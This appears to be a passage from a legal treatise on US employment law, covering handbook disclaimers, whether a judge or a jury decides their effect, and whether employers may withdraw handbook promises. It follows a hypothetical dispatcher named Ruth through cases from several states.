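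Judge Wynn had made a related point about Kaiser's practice, reasoning that if the wording of a procedure cannot override a disclaimer, it is hard to see how following that wording could. Kaiser had told employees what it intended to do and had tried to do it. She also found no evidence that Kaiser applied the steps rigidly to everyone, and she thought the training materials for managers were meant to protect the company from lawsuits.

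Both opinions rest on the principle that the employer alone decides whether to make a binding promise. A company need not offer two warnings, and Levin himself had accepted in *Toussaint* that it need not promise job security. A court that enforces the warnings against a company that openly refused to be bound gives the employee something the company never offered. Colorado's judges followed this approach in *Ferrera v. A. C. Nielsen* (1990). The employer had issued a handbook without a disclaimer in 1982 and replaced it in 1986 with one with a prominent disclaimer on the first page. LexPlug's *Ferrera v. A. C. Nielsen* explains that a clear and conspicuous disclaimer prevents an implied contract from forming.

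Brachtenbach's reply in *Swanson* was essentially Levin's, that an employer which gains its employees' trust with a promise may not then treat the promise as illusory. This argument is persuasive if the employer went out of its way to win that trust, as Liquid Air did with its drivers. It is less persuasive if the company printed the promise and the disclaimer together and gave them to every recruit on the first day, because those employees were not misled, even if they received less than they might want.

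### Where the courts really disagree

Some of the conflict disappears when the cases are sorted by where the disclaimer appeared. *Swanson* and *Allabashi* are consistent with the principle that the employer decides whether to be bound, because a company that disclaims its benefits manual can still bind itself in a separate memorandum. The Colorado Court of Appeals decided *Ferrera* and *Allabashi* only about a year apart, and it need not have changed its mind between them.

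Other cases depend on what the employer disclaimed. *Strass* is easier to accept if "not a contract" left employees unsure whether Kaiser could skip the warnings. The judges in *Nicosia* and *Maselli* objected to similar phrases for the same reason. Many of these decisions also settle less than they seem to, because the court held only that an employee could take her claim to a jury.

Courts do disagree when one manual contains both a clear disclaimer and a mandatory procedure, and the employer gave no later assurances. Jogbra told its staff in capitals that it made no commitment about individual cases and could dismiss employees without cause. The Vermont majority still sent the case to trial, though judges who follow Schwelb would have ended it. In *Swanson*, the Washington Supreme Court acknowledged that courts had divided on disclaimers in the same document as the promises, citing a Maryland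 case the employer won and an Illinois case the employee won.

The federal appeal court for the Tenth Circuit took the employee's side in *Zaccardi v. Zale Corp.* (1988), a case under New Mexico law. It held that judges should read a disclaimer in light of the parties' "norms of conduct" and the expectations based on them. The federal judges in *Greene v. Howard University* (1969), on which the *Strass* majority relied, had used almost the same words. The university had promised in its faculty handbook to notify lecturers by fixed dates if it was not renewing their appointments, "without contractual obligation to do so". Schwelb thought the court's approach suited a community of scholars better than a business. But the lecturers had a particularly good reason to rely on the dates, because after those dates it was too late to find another post for the autumn.

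### Ruth's two warnings in four versions

Suppose the freight company is deciding whether to write "we will give two written warnings" or "we may give two written warnings", and whether to print a disclaimer on the front page. The disclaimer would state that the handbook is not a contract and that the company can dismiss anyone at any time, with or without cause.

| Wording on warnings | No disclaimer | Clear disclaimer on the front page |
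|---|---|---|
| "will" | Both groups of courts would probably let Ruth sue | The courts disagree |
| "may" | Ruth probably has no claim in either group | Ruth almost certainly has no claim in either group |

If the policy says "will" and has no disclaimer, Ruth has a promise of specific treatment. In Washington, she would still have to prove that she knew about the warnings and relied on them. Judges who give disclaimers full effect would have no disclaimer to apply, and would treat her much as the Minnesota court treated Richard Mettille.

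"May" leaves the decision to the manager, so it is weaker than the "should" in Chevron's layoff policy. Without a disclaimer, Ruth's best hope is evidence of the company's past practice. If the company had warned every slow dispatcher for ten years, a Vermont judge would take that into account, since courts there consider an employer's practices as well as its written policies. If the handbook also had a disclaimer, it would be consistent with "may," and Ruth would have no mixed message to argue about.

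The case is difficult when the handbook says "will" but has a disclaimer on its front page. A judge who followed Schwelb or *Ferrera* would dismiss Ruth's claim. In the District of Columbia, the company would probably win too, because its disclaimer looks more like the insurer's in *Smith* than Kaiser's, though *Strass* gives Ruth an argument. In Vermont, *Dillon* gives her a good chance of a trial, particularly if the company usually gives the warnings. Washington is harder to predict. Ruth must show that she read page twenty and relied on it, and the company will ask how she could justifiably rely on it after reading page one. Her claim would be much stronger if a manager later told the dispatchers at a meeting that nobody loses their job without two warnings.

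The company could add the sentence from Ruth's improved notice, that it does not have to give the warnings described in the handbook, and this would help in most states. But Jogbra had also disclaimed any commitment about how it would handle individual cases, and it still faced a trial. It is safer to replace the mandatory verb in the promise with "may". The law firm Holland & Hart tells Colorado employers to avoid mandatory wording that implies they must follow a particular procedure. Ruth would then read that she may or may not get a warning, which is accurate but gives her very little reason to feel secure.

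## Does a judge or a jury decide whether a disclaimer works?

Clarke Swanson, Linda Dillon and Angela Maselli each won an appeal, but gained only the chance to put a claim to a jury. An employer with a disclaimer wants a judge to read the disclaimer, rule that it works and end the case before it reaches a jury.

Summary judgment is the usual way to have a judge decide a claim without a trial. A judge can grant it only if no fact that matters is genuinely disputed and the law entitles the side asking for it to win. The judge must also view the evidence in the light most favorable to the other side. In *Swanson*, the Washington Supreme Court therefore assumed that the driver's account of the meetings and the fight was true, and asked whether reasonable people could reach only one conclusion from it. The judge can decide a disclaimer's effect at this stage if it is a question of law, but if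 it is a question of fact, the employer has to face a jury or settle.

Letting a jury decide can cost an employer a lot of money. Denise Parker had worked for the National Honorary Beta Club, a youth organization in South Carolina, for 38 years when its board asked her about a reprimand from the new chief executive. She was afraid to answer. A board member told her that the chief executive couldn't fire her for answering, but he did so less than two weeks later. According to the National Law Review, the club asked for summary judgment because Parker had signed a disclaimer saying she was employed at will. The judge refused, partly because the form did not meet the standards in the state's disclaimer statute and partly because it did not cover later oral promises. The case went to a jury, which awarded her $868,000.

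### New Jersey divides the question

In *Nicosia*, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that conspicuousness "will always be a matter of law". It drew on commercial law, where a judge also decides whether a term is conspicuous. The judge also decides whether a disclaimer's wording is effective when the facts about it are "clear and uncontroverted", but the court added that a jury may sometimes need to decide this.

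It did not explain when that would be. The two sides rarely dispute which words are on the page, so if undisputed facts were enough for a judge to decide, juries would almost never get the question. The state's model jury instructions, published by the New Jersey Courts, use a more workable test. The judge decides when reasonable minds could not differ about whether the wording is effective, and otherwise the jury does. *Maselli* fits this test, because the appeal judges saw two reasonable readings of "contract of employment".

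Having a judge decide does not always help the employer. In *Nicosia* the trial judge ruled that Wakefern's disclaimer was ineffective, so the jury decided only whether there was a contract and whether Wakefern had broken it.

Under the model instructions, jurors read the manual as a reasonable employee would. They look for definite provisions, such as a right to specified warnings, and consider how the employer prepared and distributed the manual. Wide distribution counts in the employee's favor, though distribution to 300 people was enough in both *Woolley* and *Nicosia*. If the judge has left the jurors to judge the disclaimer's wording, they decide whether it makes clear, without confusing legal language, that the employer can fire anyone at any time without cause. If it does, there is no contract, even if everything else strongly suggests one.

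### Washington and Vermont send more to the jury

The Washington judges treated what the terms of a job are as a question of fact, and how to interpret those terms as a question of law. They considered Liquid Air's disclaimer mainly a question of fact, so a jury would have to decide whether Swanson had reasonable notice of it, whether it applied to the later memorandum, and whether the company's promises and conduct had overridden it.

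A New Jersey judge would look at how the disclaimer appeared on the page. A Washington jury would also hear how Swanson received it, including that Liquid Air had not mentioned it in a cover letter or asked him to sign anything.

Washington judges can still decide clear cases. In *Gaglidari v. Denny's Restaurants* (1991), they held as a matter of law that a handbook was a contract. They also decided that Chevron's phrase "should be given" was not a promise. Justice Dolliver, writing separately in *Swanson*, thought the Chevron case showed that the judge always decides what a handbook means. If meaning were a question of fact, he argued, the court should have let a jury interpret "should". The majority answered that reasonable minds could not differ about what the word meant. Dolliver also objected that requiring the employer to bring a disclaimer to each employee's attention rewards people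 who don't read their handbooks.

In Vermont, *Dillon* went to a jury partly because of evidence about Jogbra's usual practice. A judge can't easily deal with such evidence alone, because someone has to decide how much weight to give each witness's account.

### South Carolina changes course

South Carolina's highest court at first left almost everything to the jury. Kathy Small had worked at Springs Industries for five years when it issued a handbook with a four-step disciplinary process. The company dismissed her after one written warning, although supervisors had told staff that it would always follow the steps. In *Small v. Springs Industries, Inc* (1987), Justice Harwell wrote that the jury should decide whether the handbook, a later bulletin and the supervisors' assurances together made a contract. He also said that an employer could keep its policies advisory "merely by inserting a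 conspicuous disclaimer". The jury had awarded Small $300,000, more than she could have earned in the rest of her working life, and the court ordered a new trial on damages.

Disclaimers protected employers less than Harwell's "merely" had suggested. Kathy Fleming cleaned machines at a Borden snack factory, and Borden had added a disclaimer to its handbook the year before it dismissed her. The jury found for Borden, and Fleming argued on appeal that the judge should have ruled the disclaimer too inconspicuous to count. In *Fleming v. Borden, Inc.* (1994), Justice Toal rejected her argument and adopted Befort's view that a handbook with both promises and a disclaimer is "inherently ambiguous". On this view, a disclaimer is "merely one factor", and a judge should decide the question only if the answer is beyond any doubt. Toal also suggested in a footnote that conspicuousness was a question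 of fact.

Eight years later, this approach helped Evelyn Conner, a police dispatcher, in *Conner v. City of Forest Acres* (2002). The city's handbook stated in capitals, on its first and last pages, that all employees were at will and that nothing in it was a contract. Its section on discipline stated, also in capitals, that discipline did not have to be progressive, and Conner had signed a form accepting that she was at will. The Supreme Court of South Carolina called summary judgment a "drastic remedy" and still sent her claim to a jury, because it considered the handbook's language mandatory.

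The evidence for that was thin. The court quoted the city's statement that discipline "shall be of an increasingly progressive nature" but left out the sentence's first word, "Ordinarily". It also cited the city's statement that it would treat employees "fairly and consistently", the kind of general assurance that the Washington court had refused to treat as a promise in *Thompson*. If this handbook had to go to a jury, even a careful South Carolina employer could hardly write one that avoided a trial.

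Mondaq's *Contract Disclaimers in Employee Handbooks Can Help Avoid Legal Liability* describes South Carolina courts in this period as routinely refusing to dismiss claims based on mandatory language. The magazine *South Carolina Lawyer* (2004) discussed *Conner* among the decisions that help explain why the state passed its disclaimer statute. The statute (South Carolina General Assembly, 2004) set the disclaimer's format and made conspicuousness "a question of law".

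The court was also changing its approach, in a case about an older handbook. Emma Hessenthaler, a former director of a domestic violence shelter, claimed that the shelter had forced her out in breach of the handbook's nondiscrimination policy, and a jury awarded her $25,000. The handbook had a disclaimer in bold capitals on its first page. Hessenthaler had never read it, but her manager had read the handbook aloud to her, "cover to cover, page by page, word for word".

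In 2003 the court held that whether the handbook was a contract was a question for the jury. It then reheard the case twice and withdrew two opinions. Meanwhile, in *Horton v. Darby Elec. Co., Inc* (2004), Toal, by then chief justice, considered a manual that gave managers discretion over discipline. David Horton, a vice president, admitted that he had read and understood it, and the court ruled for his employer as a matter of law.

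In *Hessenthaler v. Tri-County Sister Help, Inc* (2005), Toal held that the judge should not have let the jury decide. The handbook's disclaimer, in bold capitals on the front page, was conspicuous as a matter of law. The nondiscrimination policy was not a promise because it did not commit the shelter to specific treatment in a specific situation or to any procedure before dismissing an employee.

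The court did not overrule *Fleming* or *Conner*, and it repeated that a handbook with both promises and a disclaimer should usually go to a jury. But judges could now decide more questions before a case reached a jury. In *Grant v. Mount Vernon Mills, Inc.* (2006), Judge Kittredge ended a case without a trial because the disciplinary policy did not cover salaried staff like Grant and did not bind the company anyway. Under *Grant*'s test, an employee needs a policy that applies to her, procedures that bind the employer, and no conspicuous and appropriate disclaimer. The U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina was still using this test in *Evans v. Quintiles Transnational* (2015).

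Judges can use the same power to find that a contract exists. Erskine College had printed "This is not a contract of employment" at the bottom of almost every page of its faculty manual, but in *Crenshaw v. Erskine College* (2020), Justice Few held that the manual was a contract with tenured professors as a matter of law, because tenure is by its nature a promise. He thought a jury might have to decide the disclaimer's effect for other staff. William Crenshaw still lost his $600,000 verdict, because he had not asked for the faculty hearing that the manual offered him before his dismissal became final. A dissenting judge accused the majority of "invading the province of the jury".

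### Who should decide?

The best argument for leaving disclaimers to judges is predictability. Under the 2004 statute, an employer in South Carolina can compare its disclaimer with a fixed format and predict fairly well whether a judge will find it conspicuous. A jury gives no reasons, and its verdict does not bind the next jury, so an employer whose disclaimer survives one trial may have to defend the same disclaimer in another. The employer may settle a claim it would probably have won. Gregory, the dissenting justice in *Small*, feared that employers would respond by withdrawing their handbooks.

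Judges can be unpredictable, though. The same court gave opposite answers about Hessenthaler's handbook in 2003 and 2005, and the litigation ended nine years after she lost her job.

The argument for juries rests on the legal test, which in New Jersey is how a reasonable employee would understand the manual. Most jurors have been employees, while a judge is a lawyer who already knows what "not contractual" means. The trial judge in *Nicosia* found that Wakefern had used language a lawyer would understand but an employee would not. Jurors are also better placed to decide what a manager promised at a meeting, because they hear the witnesses.

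Employers fear that jurors will ignore a disclaimer out of sympathy for the fired employee. Kim's survey partly supports this fear. Most of her respondents thought the law forbade arbitrary dismissal even when the manual plainly allowed it, and jurors who share that belief may give a disclaimer too little weight. But in Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's experiments, ordinary people were more willing than legally trained people to hold a buyer to fine print that contradicted what the seller had said, and Fleming's jury found for the employer. None of the researchers tested jurors on a handbook disclaimer, so it is not clear that employees would do better with a jury than with a judge.

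New Jersey's division seems the most sensible. A judge can compare one page's layout with others, and employers need consistent rulings so they know which layouts to copy. The risk is that judges will keep approving capitals after experiments have shown that capitals do little to help readers. If the wording has two reasonable meanings, a jury should choose between them, because what matters is how employees would read it. *Fleming* went too far, because if every combination of a promise and a disclaimer is ambiguous, hardly any disclaimer can keep a case from a jury.

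### The questions in order

Suppose Ruth, the dispatcher, sues because her company skipped the two warnings in its handbook. The trial court would work through roughly these questions. The judge considers most of them when the company asks for summary judgment and sends the jury only those that remain open.

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the policy on warnings cover Ruth? | The judge, unless the facts are in dispute |
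| Is it definite enough to be a promise? | The judge if there is only one reasonable answer, otherwise the jury |
| Is the disclaimer conspicuous? | The judge in New Jersey and, under the 2004 statute, in South Carolina. In Washington, the jury decides any real dispute about whether Ruth had reasonable notice |
| Does its wording tell her that the company can dismiss her without cause? | The judge if there is only one reasonable reading, otherwise the jury |
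| Did later promises or the company's usual practice override it? | The jury in Washington and Vermont, if there is enough evidence |
| Did the company break its promise? | The jury, unless the evidence allows only one answer |
| How much should it pay? | The jury, though a judge can set aside an excessive award |

Breach is simple to decide if the company promised warnings and gave none, but harder if it promised to dismiss people only for good cause. In South Carolina, the jury asks whether the employer reasonably and in good faith believed that it had cause, not whether the employee did anything wrong. In an opinion published by South Carolina Courts, two employees, Lingard and Williams, had enough evidence of a contract that they would normally have reached a jury, but they lost because their employer had such a belief. The New Jersey committee noted that the state's courts had not yet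 decided whether a reasonable belief was enough.

If Ruth's company had used the "Welcome aboard" paragraph on page three, a New Jersey judge would probably rule that it was not conspicuous. The company could not then rely on the disclaimer, and a jury would decide whether the handbook was a contract. If the company had used the rewritten notice on the front page, the judge would probably find it conspicuous and clear, and Ruth's case would end without a jury hearing why the new manager dismissed her.

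## Can an employer take a handbook promise back?

Even if a judge or jury decides that Ruth's handbook promised her two warnings, the freight company may argue that it withdrew the promise before dismissing her. In *Toussaint*, the Michigan Supreme Court said that an employer could tell its staff that policies might change. Justice Levin did not say what would happen if the employer never told them. In one passage he seemed to assume that it could still change its policies, writing that a policy could bind an employer that was free to amend it "without notice to the employee".

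Courts in Michigan and California let an employer withdraw a handbook promise after reasonable notice, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Employment Law* takes the same approach. Courts in Arizona and Illinois instead require the employee to agree and to get something new in return, even when the employer only adds a disclaimer to an old handbook.

### Michigan lets the employer change its policy

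Kenneth Bankey was a salesman at Storer Broadcasting for thirteen years. In its 1980 personnel digest, Storer said it could discharge an employee "for cause". In January 1981, seven months after *Toussaint*, it issued a new edition stating that employment was "at the will of the company". It dismissed Bankey that March, citing poor performance. A federal trial judge ruled that Storer could not change the terms for people who already worked there, and a jury awarded Bankey $55,000.

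The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, was unsure what Michigan law required, so it asked the Michigan Supreme Court through a procedure called certification. In *In re Certified Question* (1989), usually called *Bankey*, the Michigan Supreme Court answered that an employer could replace a just-cause policy with at-will employment even if it had never reserved the right to do so. All seven justices agreed with that answer. Justice Griffin wrote the main opinion, which three other justices joined.

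Griffin was not persuaded by either side's contract argument. Storer argued that it offered Bankey a new contract every morning, which he accepted by coming to work. Griffin found this "strikingly artificial", because hardly anyone considers each morning whether to renew their contract. Bankey argued that Storer needed his agreement to change the terms. But under *Toussaint* the just-cause policy could bind Storer without any agreement between them, so Griffin saw no reason to apply the strict rules on changing a contract.

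Griffin reasoned instead from the employer's benefit, as Levin had in *Toussaint*. When an employer replaces a just-cause policy with at-will employment, it loses the loyalty the policy produced, so courts no longer have a reason to hold it to the old terms. He added that people understand a "policy" as a flexible guide. If an employer had to renegotiate with each person, it could owe employees different things depending on which editions of the handbook they had worked under.

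Griffin argued that a promise can still have value if the employer can later withdraw it, since unions bargain hard for job security in agreements that expire after a few years. He also set two limits on withdrawal. An employer may not change its policy in bad faith, for example by suspending a just-cause rule to fire a particular person and then restoring it. It must also give reasonable notice to all affected employees, and should not quietly revoke a policy it announced with fanfare.

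Levin, still on the court, agreed that employers could change their policies but doubted that notice was enough. If notice had to be uniform, someone with twenty years' service might get no more than someone hired a month earlier. He also questioned the purpose of notice, since a few weeks or months would not help most people who care about job security find another employer that offers it. He thought long-serving employees might deserve some further remedy but did not say what. His objection exposes a gap in Griffin's reasoning, because although Storer would get no more loyalty from the old policy after 1981, it had already benefited from that policy for years.

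Storer won on the law, and in *Bankey v. Storer Broadcasting Company* (1989) the Sixth Circuit set aside the $55,000 and ordered a new trial. The court saw no evidence of bad faith, but whether Storer had given its staff reasonable notice remained undecided.

### Pacific Bell's job-security policy

The most disputed of the four cases concerned a promise that included a condition for ending it. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell promised its managers "employment security". If it eliminated a manager's job, it would retrain the manager and find them another one. It said it would keep the policy "so long as" no change would "materially affect Pacific Bell's business plan achievement". The company told managers that this condition referred to a serious financial situation and was not intended as an "easy out".

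In January 1990 the chief executive warned managers that the policy might not last. In October 1991 Pacific Bell announced that it would end the policy on April 1, 1992, to gain flexibility and compete better. Under the replacement, a manager whose job disappeared had 60 days to find another post in the company. Managers who found none could leave with severance pay if they signed a release of their legal claims. Managers who stayed got better pensions.

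Sixty former managers sued, and the fifty-two who had signed releases lost. The other eight won in the federal trial court, because Pacific Bell chose not to argue that its finances had reached the point described in the policy. It argued that it could end the policy regardless. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California and Arizona, asked California's highest court to answer that question.

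In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court decided for the company by four votes to three. Justice Chin began with a point that both sides accepted, that the policy was a unilateral contract and the managers had accepted it by continuing to work. An employer can end such a contract if it has no definite duration, he held, provided that the employer

- has kept the promise in force for a reasonable time,
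- gives reasonable notice, and
- does not interfere with vested benefits, meaning benefits that employees have already earned.

Pacific Bell did not have to give employees anything new in exchange for the change. Chin reasoned that if employees could accept the original promise by staying at work, they could accept the new terms the same way. He did not think the company's power to change the policy made the promise illusory, because Pacific Bell had to follow the policy for as long as it was in force.

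The managers replied that this contract had a definite duration because Pacific Bell had said what would end it. Chin answered that a future event sets a definite duration only if people can tell whether it has happened. He thought nobody could reasonably measure whether a change in the economy or in public policy had materially affected a business plan. The policy was therefore indefinite, and Pacific Bell had met all three requirements. It had kept the policy for about six years, given ample notice, and taken away nothing the managers had already earned.

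Chief Justice George, dissenting, pointed out that Pacific Bell had never claimed the condition was impossible to measure. In the Ninth Circuit it had called the condition "a specific economic standard", and in California it conceded that the condition had not occurred, which it could hardly have known if the condition were impossible to measure. A large company has to assess its finances and report them to its shareholders. California judges had also enforced vaguer terms, including a distribution agreement that was to last as long as the goods found a "ready sale".

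George's argument on this point is very hard to answer. In most handbook cases the employer doesn't say how long its promise will last, so a court has to decide. Pacific Bell had said how long its promise would last and had told its managers not to worry about the company having an easy way out, but the majority still gave it one.

He also objected that Pacific Bell had used the promise to keep its managers when they could easily have found other jobs, then dropped it when they most needed it. In his view, the company could offer different terms to new recruits, but had to give existing managers something extra and get their agreement. He left open whether the improved pensions were enough.

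Employers can still make firmer promises after the decision. Pacific Bell conceded that it could not have cancelled a policy of definite duration early, so in California a promise to keep a rule until the end of 2028 would probably hold, while a promise to keep it as long as business conditions allow would not. The same distinction could matter for other conditional policies, including the AI safety frameworks that developers also revise.

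A later California case shows that "reasonable time" can be an obstacle for an employer. An automobile association had promised senior sales agents that they could keep working under relaxed sales quotas, and then eliminated the policy. According to the law firm Proskauer's case note, *McCaskey v. California State Auto. Ass'n* (2010), three agents lost in the trial court, but the appeals court reversed because the parties disputed whether the association had honored the policy for an agreed time or, if there was none, for a reasonable time. In *New Decision Restricts Right to Fire 'At-Will' Employees*, the lawyer Russell Glazer (2010) concluded more broadly that even at-will employees may have a claim if their employer fires them for a reason it had promised not to use.

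### Arizona requires agreement and payment

ITT Cannon, a defense contractor in the Phoenix area, had long promised its hourly workers that it would lay people off in reverse order of seniority. In 1989 it added two clauses to the welcome statement on the first page of its handbook. One disclaimed any guarantee of continued employment, and the other reserved the right to "amend, modify or cancel" the handbook. Employees signed a form acknowledging receipt. In April 1993 ITT replaced seniority with a test based on ability and documented performance. Ten days after the change took effect, it laid off three workers hired between 1960 and 1979, while keeping people with less service. It laid off three more within nine months.

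A federal trial judge ruled for ITT, reasoning that the latest handbook always governs. The Ninth Circuit again certified the question to the Arizona Supreme Court, asking it to assume that the seniority rule had become part of the workers' contracts. In *Demasse v. ITT Corporation* (1999), the Arizona court held 3–2 that ITT could not change the rule on its own.

Justice Feldman's majority opinion applied the ordinary rule that changing a contract requires an offer, acceptance and consideration. The 1989 handbook was therefore only an offer to change the old terms. The workers had not accepted it by continuing to work, because they were already doing that under the old contract, and they should not have to resign to keep their rights. ITT had also given them nothing in return for the change. Feldman thought it absurd that an employer could threaten to break its promise and then count continued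 employment as consideration for being released from it.

The signed forms did not help ITT either. In them, the workers had only acknowledged receiving the handbook and accepted responsibility for reading and complying with it. Feldman held that to give up their seniority rights, they had to know about the new term, understand how it affected their existing rights, and clearly agree to it. ITT had added the right to amend, like the disclaimer, after making the promise, so it could not use that right to remove the workers' existing rights without their agreement.

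Feldman rejected *Bankey*. He argued that an employer free to withdraw job security at will could tell an employee that it was revoking the promise and dismissing her that same day. The example shows why a rule without notice would be useless, but it does not really apply to Griffin's rule, which required notice and good faith. ITT's conduct illustrates the problem better. The company changed the policy for its whole hourly workforce, apparently for business reasons, and began laying off senior workers ten days later.

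Vice Chief Justice Jones, dissenting, thought the majority had turned a policy into something stronger than a union contract, which usually lasts three years. He also noted that the workers had known since 1989 that ITT might change the rule. Justice Martone added that an employer "would have to think long and hard" before removing a valuable benefit from 10,000 people to get rid of one. That is a strong deterrent when the employer wants to dismiss one person, but it protects workers much less when the employer wants to lay off many at once, as Pacific Bell and ITT did, because the savings may then easily justify the lost goodwill.

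Feldman did not think employers would have to stop updating their handbooks. Most of what a handbook contains, such as opening hours and rules of conduct, is not a promise, and employers can revise it freely.

### A disclaimer twelve years late

In 1971, Holy Cross Hospital in Chicago issued a handbook that said it would choose whom to dismiss in job cuts according to factors including length of service, and would put those dismissed on a priority list for rehiring for a year. In 1983 it added a disclaimer stating that its policies were not a contract and that it could end anyone's employment at any time. In November 1991 it discharged four nurses, all of whom it had hired by 1972.

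In *Doyle v. Holy Cross Hospital* (1999), the Illinois Supreme Court held by five votes to one that the disclaimer did not bind the nurses. Illinois had enforced handbook promises since 1987 under traditional contract principles, and Justice Miller applied the same principles to the change. Because the hospital was taking rights away, it had to provide consideration, and it gave the nurses nothing for the disclaimer. Treating their continued work as acceptance would mean that they could keep their rights only by quitting the jobs those rights protected.

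The hospital argued that if continued work was not consideration for a worse handbook, it could not be consideration for a better one either, so the nurses could not claim any later improvements. Miller answered that when an employer offers a new benefit, the employee's continued work is consideration for it, but when the employer removes a benefit, the employee keeps working and the employer offers nothing new in return.

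Justice Heiple, the lone dissenter on this point, objected that no published Illinois decision in 1971 had treated a handbook as a contract, so the hospital could not have known that it needed to reserve the right to change its policy. Griffin had made a similar point about employers that had failed to anticipate *Toussaint*. This argument is strong for old handbooks but weaker for new ones, because any employer writing a handbook today can reserve that right in the first edition. Miller limited the court's ruling to employers that had not reserved it from the start.

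The Illinois Appellate Court later applied the rule, finding that disclaimers had not changed an existing employee's contract because he had received no consideration for them.

### What the employer promised in the first place

Much of the disagreement is about how courts should read a handbook promise that doesn't say how long it will last. "We will give two written warnings" could mean that employees will get warnings while the policy is in force, or that people who work under the policy will get them for as long as they stay. Under the first reading, the company can withdraw the policy without breaking its promise, but under the second it needs the employee's agreement.

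Griffin preferred the first reading because of the word "policy", and he quoted a treatise by the lawyer Henry Perritt that spelled out such a promise, including the words "unless I change this policy before you are discharged". That reading is probably closer to what most employees expect, since few would assume that a handbook rule will never change, although they would expect to hear about a change first. The Arizona judges did not have to choose between the two readings, because the Ninth Circuit had asked them to assume that the seniority rule was already a term of the contract.

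The first reading fits *Bankey* well and *Asmus* badly, since Pacific Bell had stated when its promise would end. Chin also needed ordinary contract law to support his result, while Griffin had openly set that law aside. George objected that the textbook passage Chin relied on did not concern changes to an existing contract. George was right that contract law usually requires something in exchange when one side accepts less than it was owed. Michigan's approach is more consistent, because a court that has enforced a promise without a bargain can also let the employer withdraw it without one.

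### Promises already earned

Even the courts that allow withdrawal protect what employees have already earned. Griffin noted that his answer might differ for vested benefits, and cited Michigan cases on pensions, death benefits and severance pay. But he and Chin both held, without giving much of a reason, that protection against dismissal does not vest. This may be because a pension or severance payment often grows with each year of service and so looks like wages paid late, whereas a promise of warnings before dismissal gives a new recruit and a veteran the same thing.

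Whether an employee is owed promised severance pay can depend on whether the job ended before the employer withdrew the promise. Cain, whose 1956 case Levin had relied on in *Toussaint*, lost his job while his employer's separation-pay policy was still in force, so he was entitled to the money. In *Klein v. HP Pelzer Automotive Systems, Inc* (2014), according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, the company's chief executive wrote to Douglas and Amy Klein in 2009 promising at least a year's pay if their employment ended "in any manner". The company withdrew the promise in June 2011, and the Kleins resigned that August and claimed the money. The Michigan Court of Appeals held that the letters were only a policy, which the company had revoked before any right to the pay vested.

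That result is debatable. The chief executive had written to two people by name, and Levin had said in *Bankey* that a policy change cannot end an individual agreement. A Michigan appeal court took a similar view in 1990, in a case that George cited, and asked how an employee could ever reject such a change without leaving. The Kleins had rejected theirs through a lawyer and still lost, because the court in their case thought the letters required nothing in return and so had never become a contract.

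### How much notice is reasonable?

None of these courts specified how many days' notice an employer must give. Pacific Bell gave its managers more than five months' notice, after a general warning nearly two years earlier, and Chin called this "more than reasonable". In *Klein*, the company withdrew the promise about eight weeks before the resignations took effect, and the judges accepted that too. Bankey lost his job within three months of Storer's new digest, and the Sixth Circuit left the question open.

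The content of the notice probably matters as much as its length. If an employer adds a disclaimer to a new edition without mentioning it, many employees will not realize that they have lost anything. Feldman cited a New Jersey case about the Claridge casino, which had explained its first handbook to staff at an orientation but did not explain the disclaimer it added to a later edition. The judges held that the disclaimer had not taken effect. A careful employer would tell staff which promise it was ending and when.

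### Ruth and the new edition

Suppose Ruth's company promised two warnings before dismissal in its January 2023 handbook, which had no disclaimer and did not reserve the right to change it. On March 1, 2025, the company gives all its employees a new edition that takes effect on June 1. The first page has the clear notice from the earlier example, and a cover letter explains that the company no longer promises warnings. Ruth signs a receipt and keeps working. In September her manager dismisses her for being slow, without a warning.

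In Michigan she would very likely lose, because the company gave everyone three months' notice and nothing suggests it was targeting her. She would probably lose in California as well, though she could argue that two years and five months was not a reasonable time to keep the promise. In Arizona and Illinois, if the original promise was binding, it still protects her even though she signed the receipt.

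Small changes to the facts would alter the result.

| What happens | Michigan and California | Arizona and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| The company dismisses Ruth in April, before the new edition takes effect | The old promise applies | The old promise applies |
| It dismisses her in September | She probably has no claim | The old promise applies |
| It hires a colleague in July and dismisses him in September | He has no claim | He has no claim |
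| It withdraws the promise on Monday, dismisses Ruth on Tuesday and restores the promise a month later | The old promise applies, because the change was in bad faith and without proper notice | The old promise applies |
| It had clearly reserved the right to withdraw the promise in the 2023 handbook | She probably has no claim | She probably has no claim |

In Arizona or Illinois, the company could end the promise by offering Ruth a bonus, explaining that she would give up her right to warnings in exchange, and asking her to sign. An ordinary annual raise would probably not be enough, since she would have received it anyway. If she refused, she would keep her right to warnings, while newer dispatchers would not have it.

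She might still lose her job. The company promised warnings only before a dismissal for poor work, and she is otherwise an at-will employee, so it could try to dismiss her for refusing to sign. A judge might see this as a way around the promise, but neither *Demasse* nor *Doyle* settles the point, because the employers in those cases never made an offer that the workers could refuse.

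## How far do the states and the Restatement agree?

Courts in Arizona and Michigan agree that a handbook promise can bind an employer, but they disagree about how the employer can withdraw it. Courts in a few states don't accept that such promises can be binding, and others require a commitment so explicit that few employees can show one. The American Law Institute tried to state a common rule in its *Restatement of Employment Law* (2015). A restatement is only advice to judges, so each state's courts decide whether to follow it.

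### Counting the states

In a 2001 *Monthly Labor Review* article, Muhl counted 38 states that recognized an implied-contract exception to at-will employment as of October 2000. In 2017, Befort gave no number but thought it clear that the "vast majority" of states accept that a handbook can bind an employer. The implied-contract exception is one of three that courts commonly make. The other two cover dismissals that violate public policy and dismissals in bad faith. Phillips noted in *Disclaimers of Wrongful Discharge Liability* that a few states had adopted none of the three.

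Counts of "implied-contract" states differ partly because courts keep deciding cases and partly because some states are hard to classify. In 2006 Rhode Island's highest court said the disclaimer in the case before it would defeat the claim even if the court were to enforce handbook promises. In 2007 an Indiana appeals court declined to decide whether a handbook can change at-will employment. New Hampshire's courts have enforced handbook promises about benefits, but it is unclear whether they would enforce one about job security. New York enforces some handbook promises but requires them to be express, so a count could include it or leave it out.

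Montana is a special case because a statute has replaced these claims. After a probationary period, an employer there needs good cause to dismiss someone, and an employee may also have a claim if the employer violated its own written personnel policy. The statute bars separate claims for breach of an express or implied contract over a dismissal.

| Approach | States | Leading cases |
|---|---|---|
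| Courts enforce a handbook promise as a unilateral contract | New Jersey, Minnesota, California, Connecticut, Iowa and most others | *Pine River* (1983), *Woolley* (1985) |
| Courts enforce it because of the expectations or reliance it creates | Michigan. Colorado, Oklahoma, Vermont and Washington use this as an alternative to contract | *Toussaint* (1980) |
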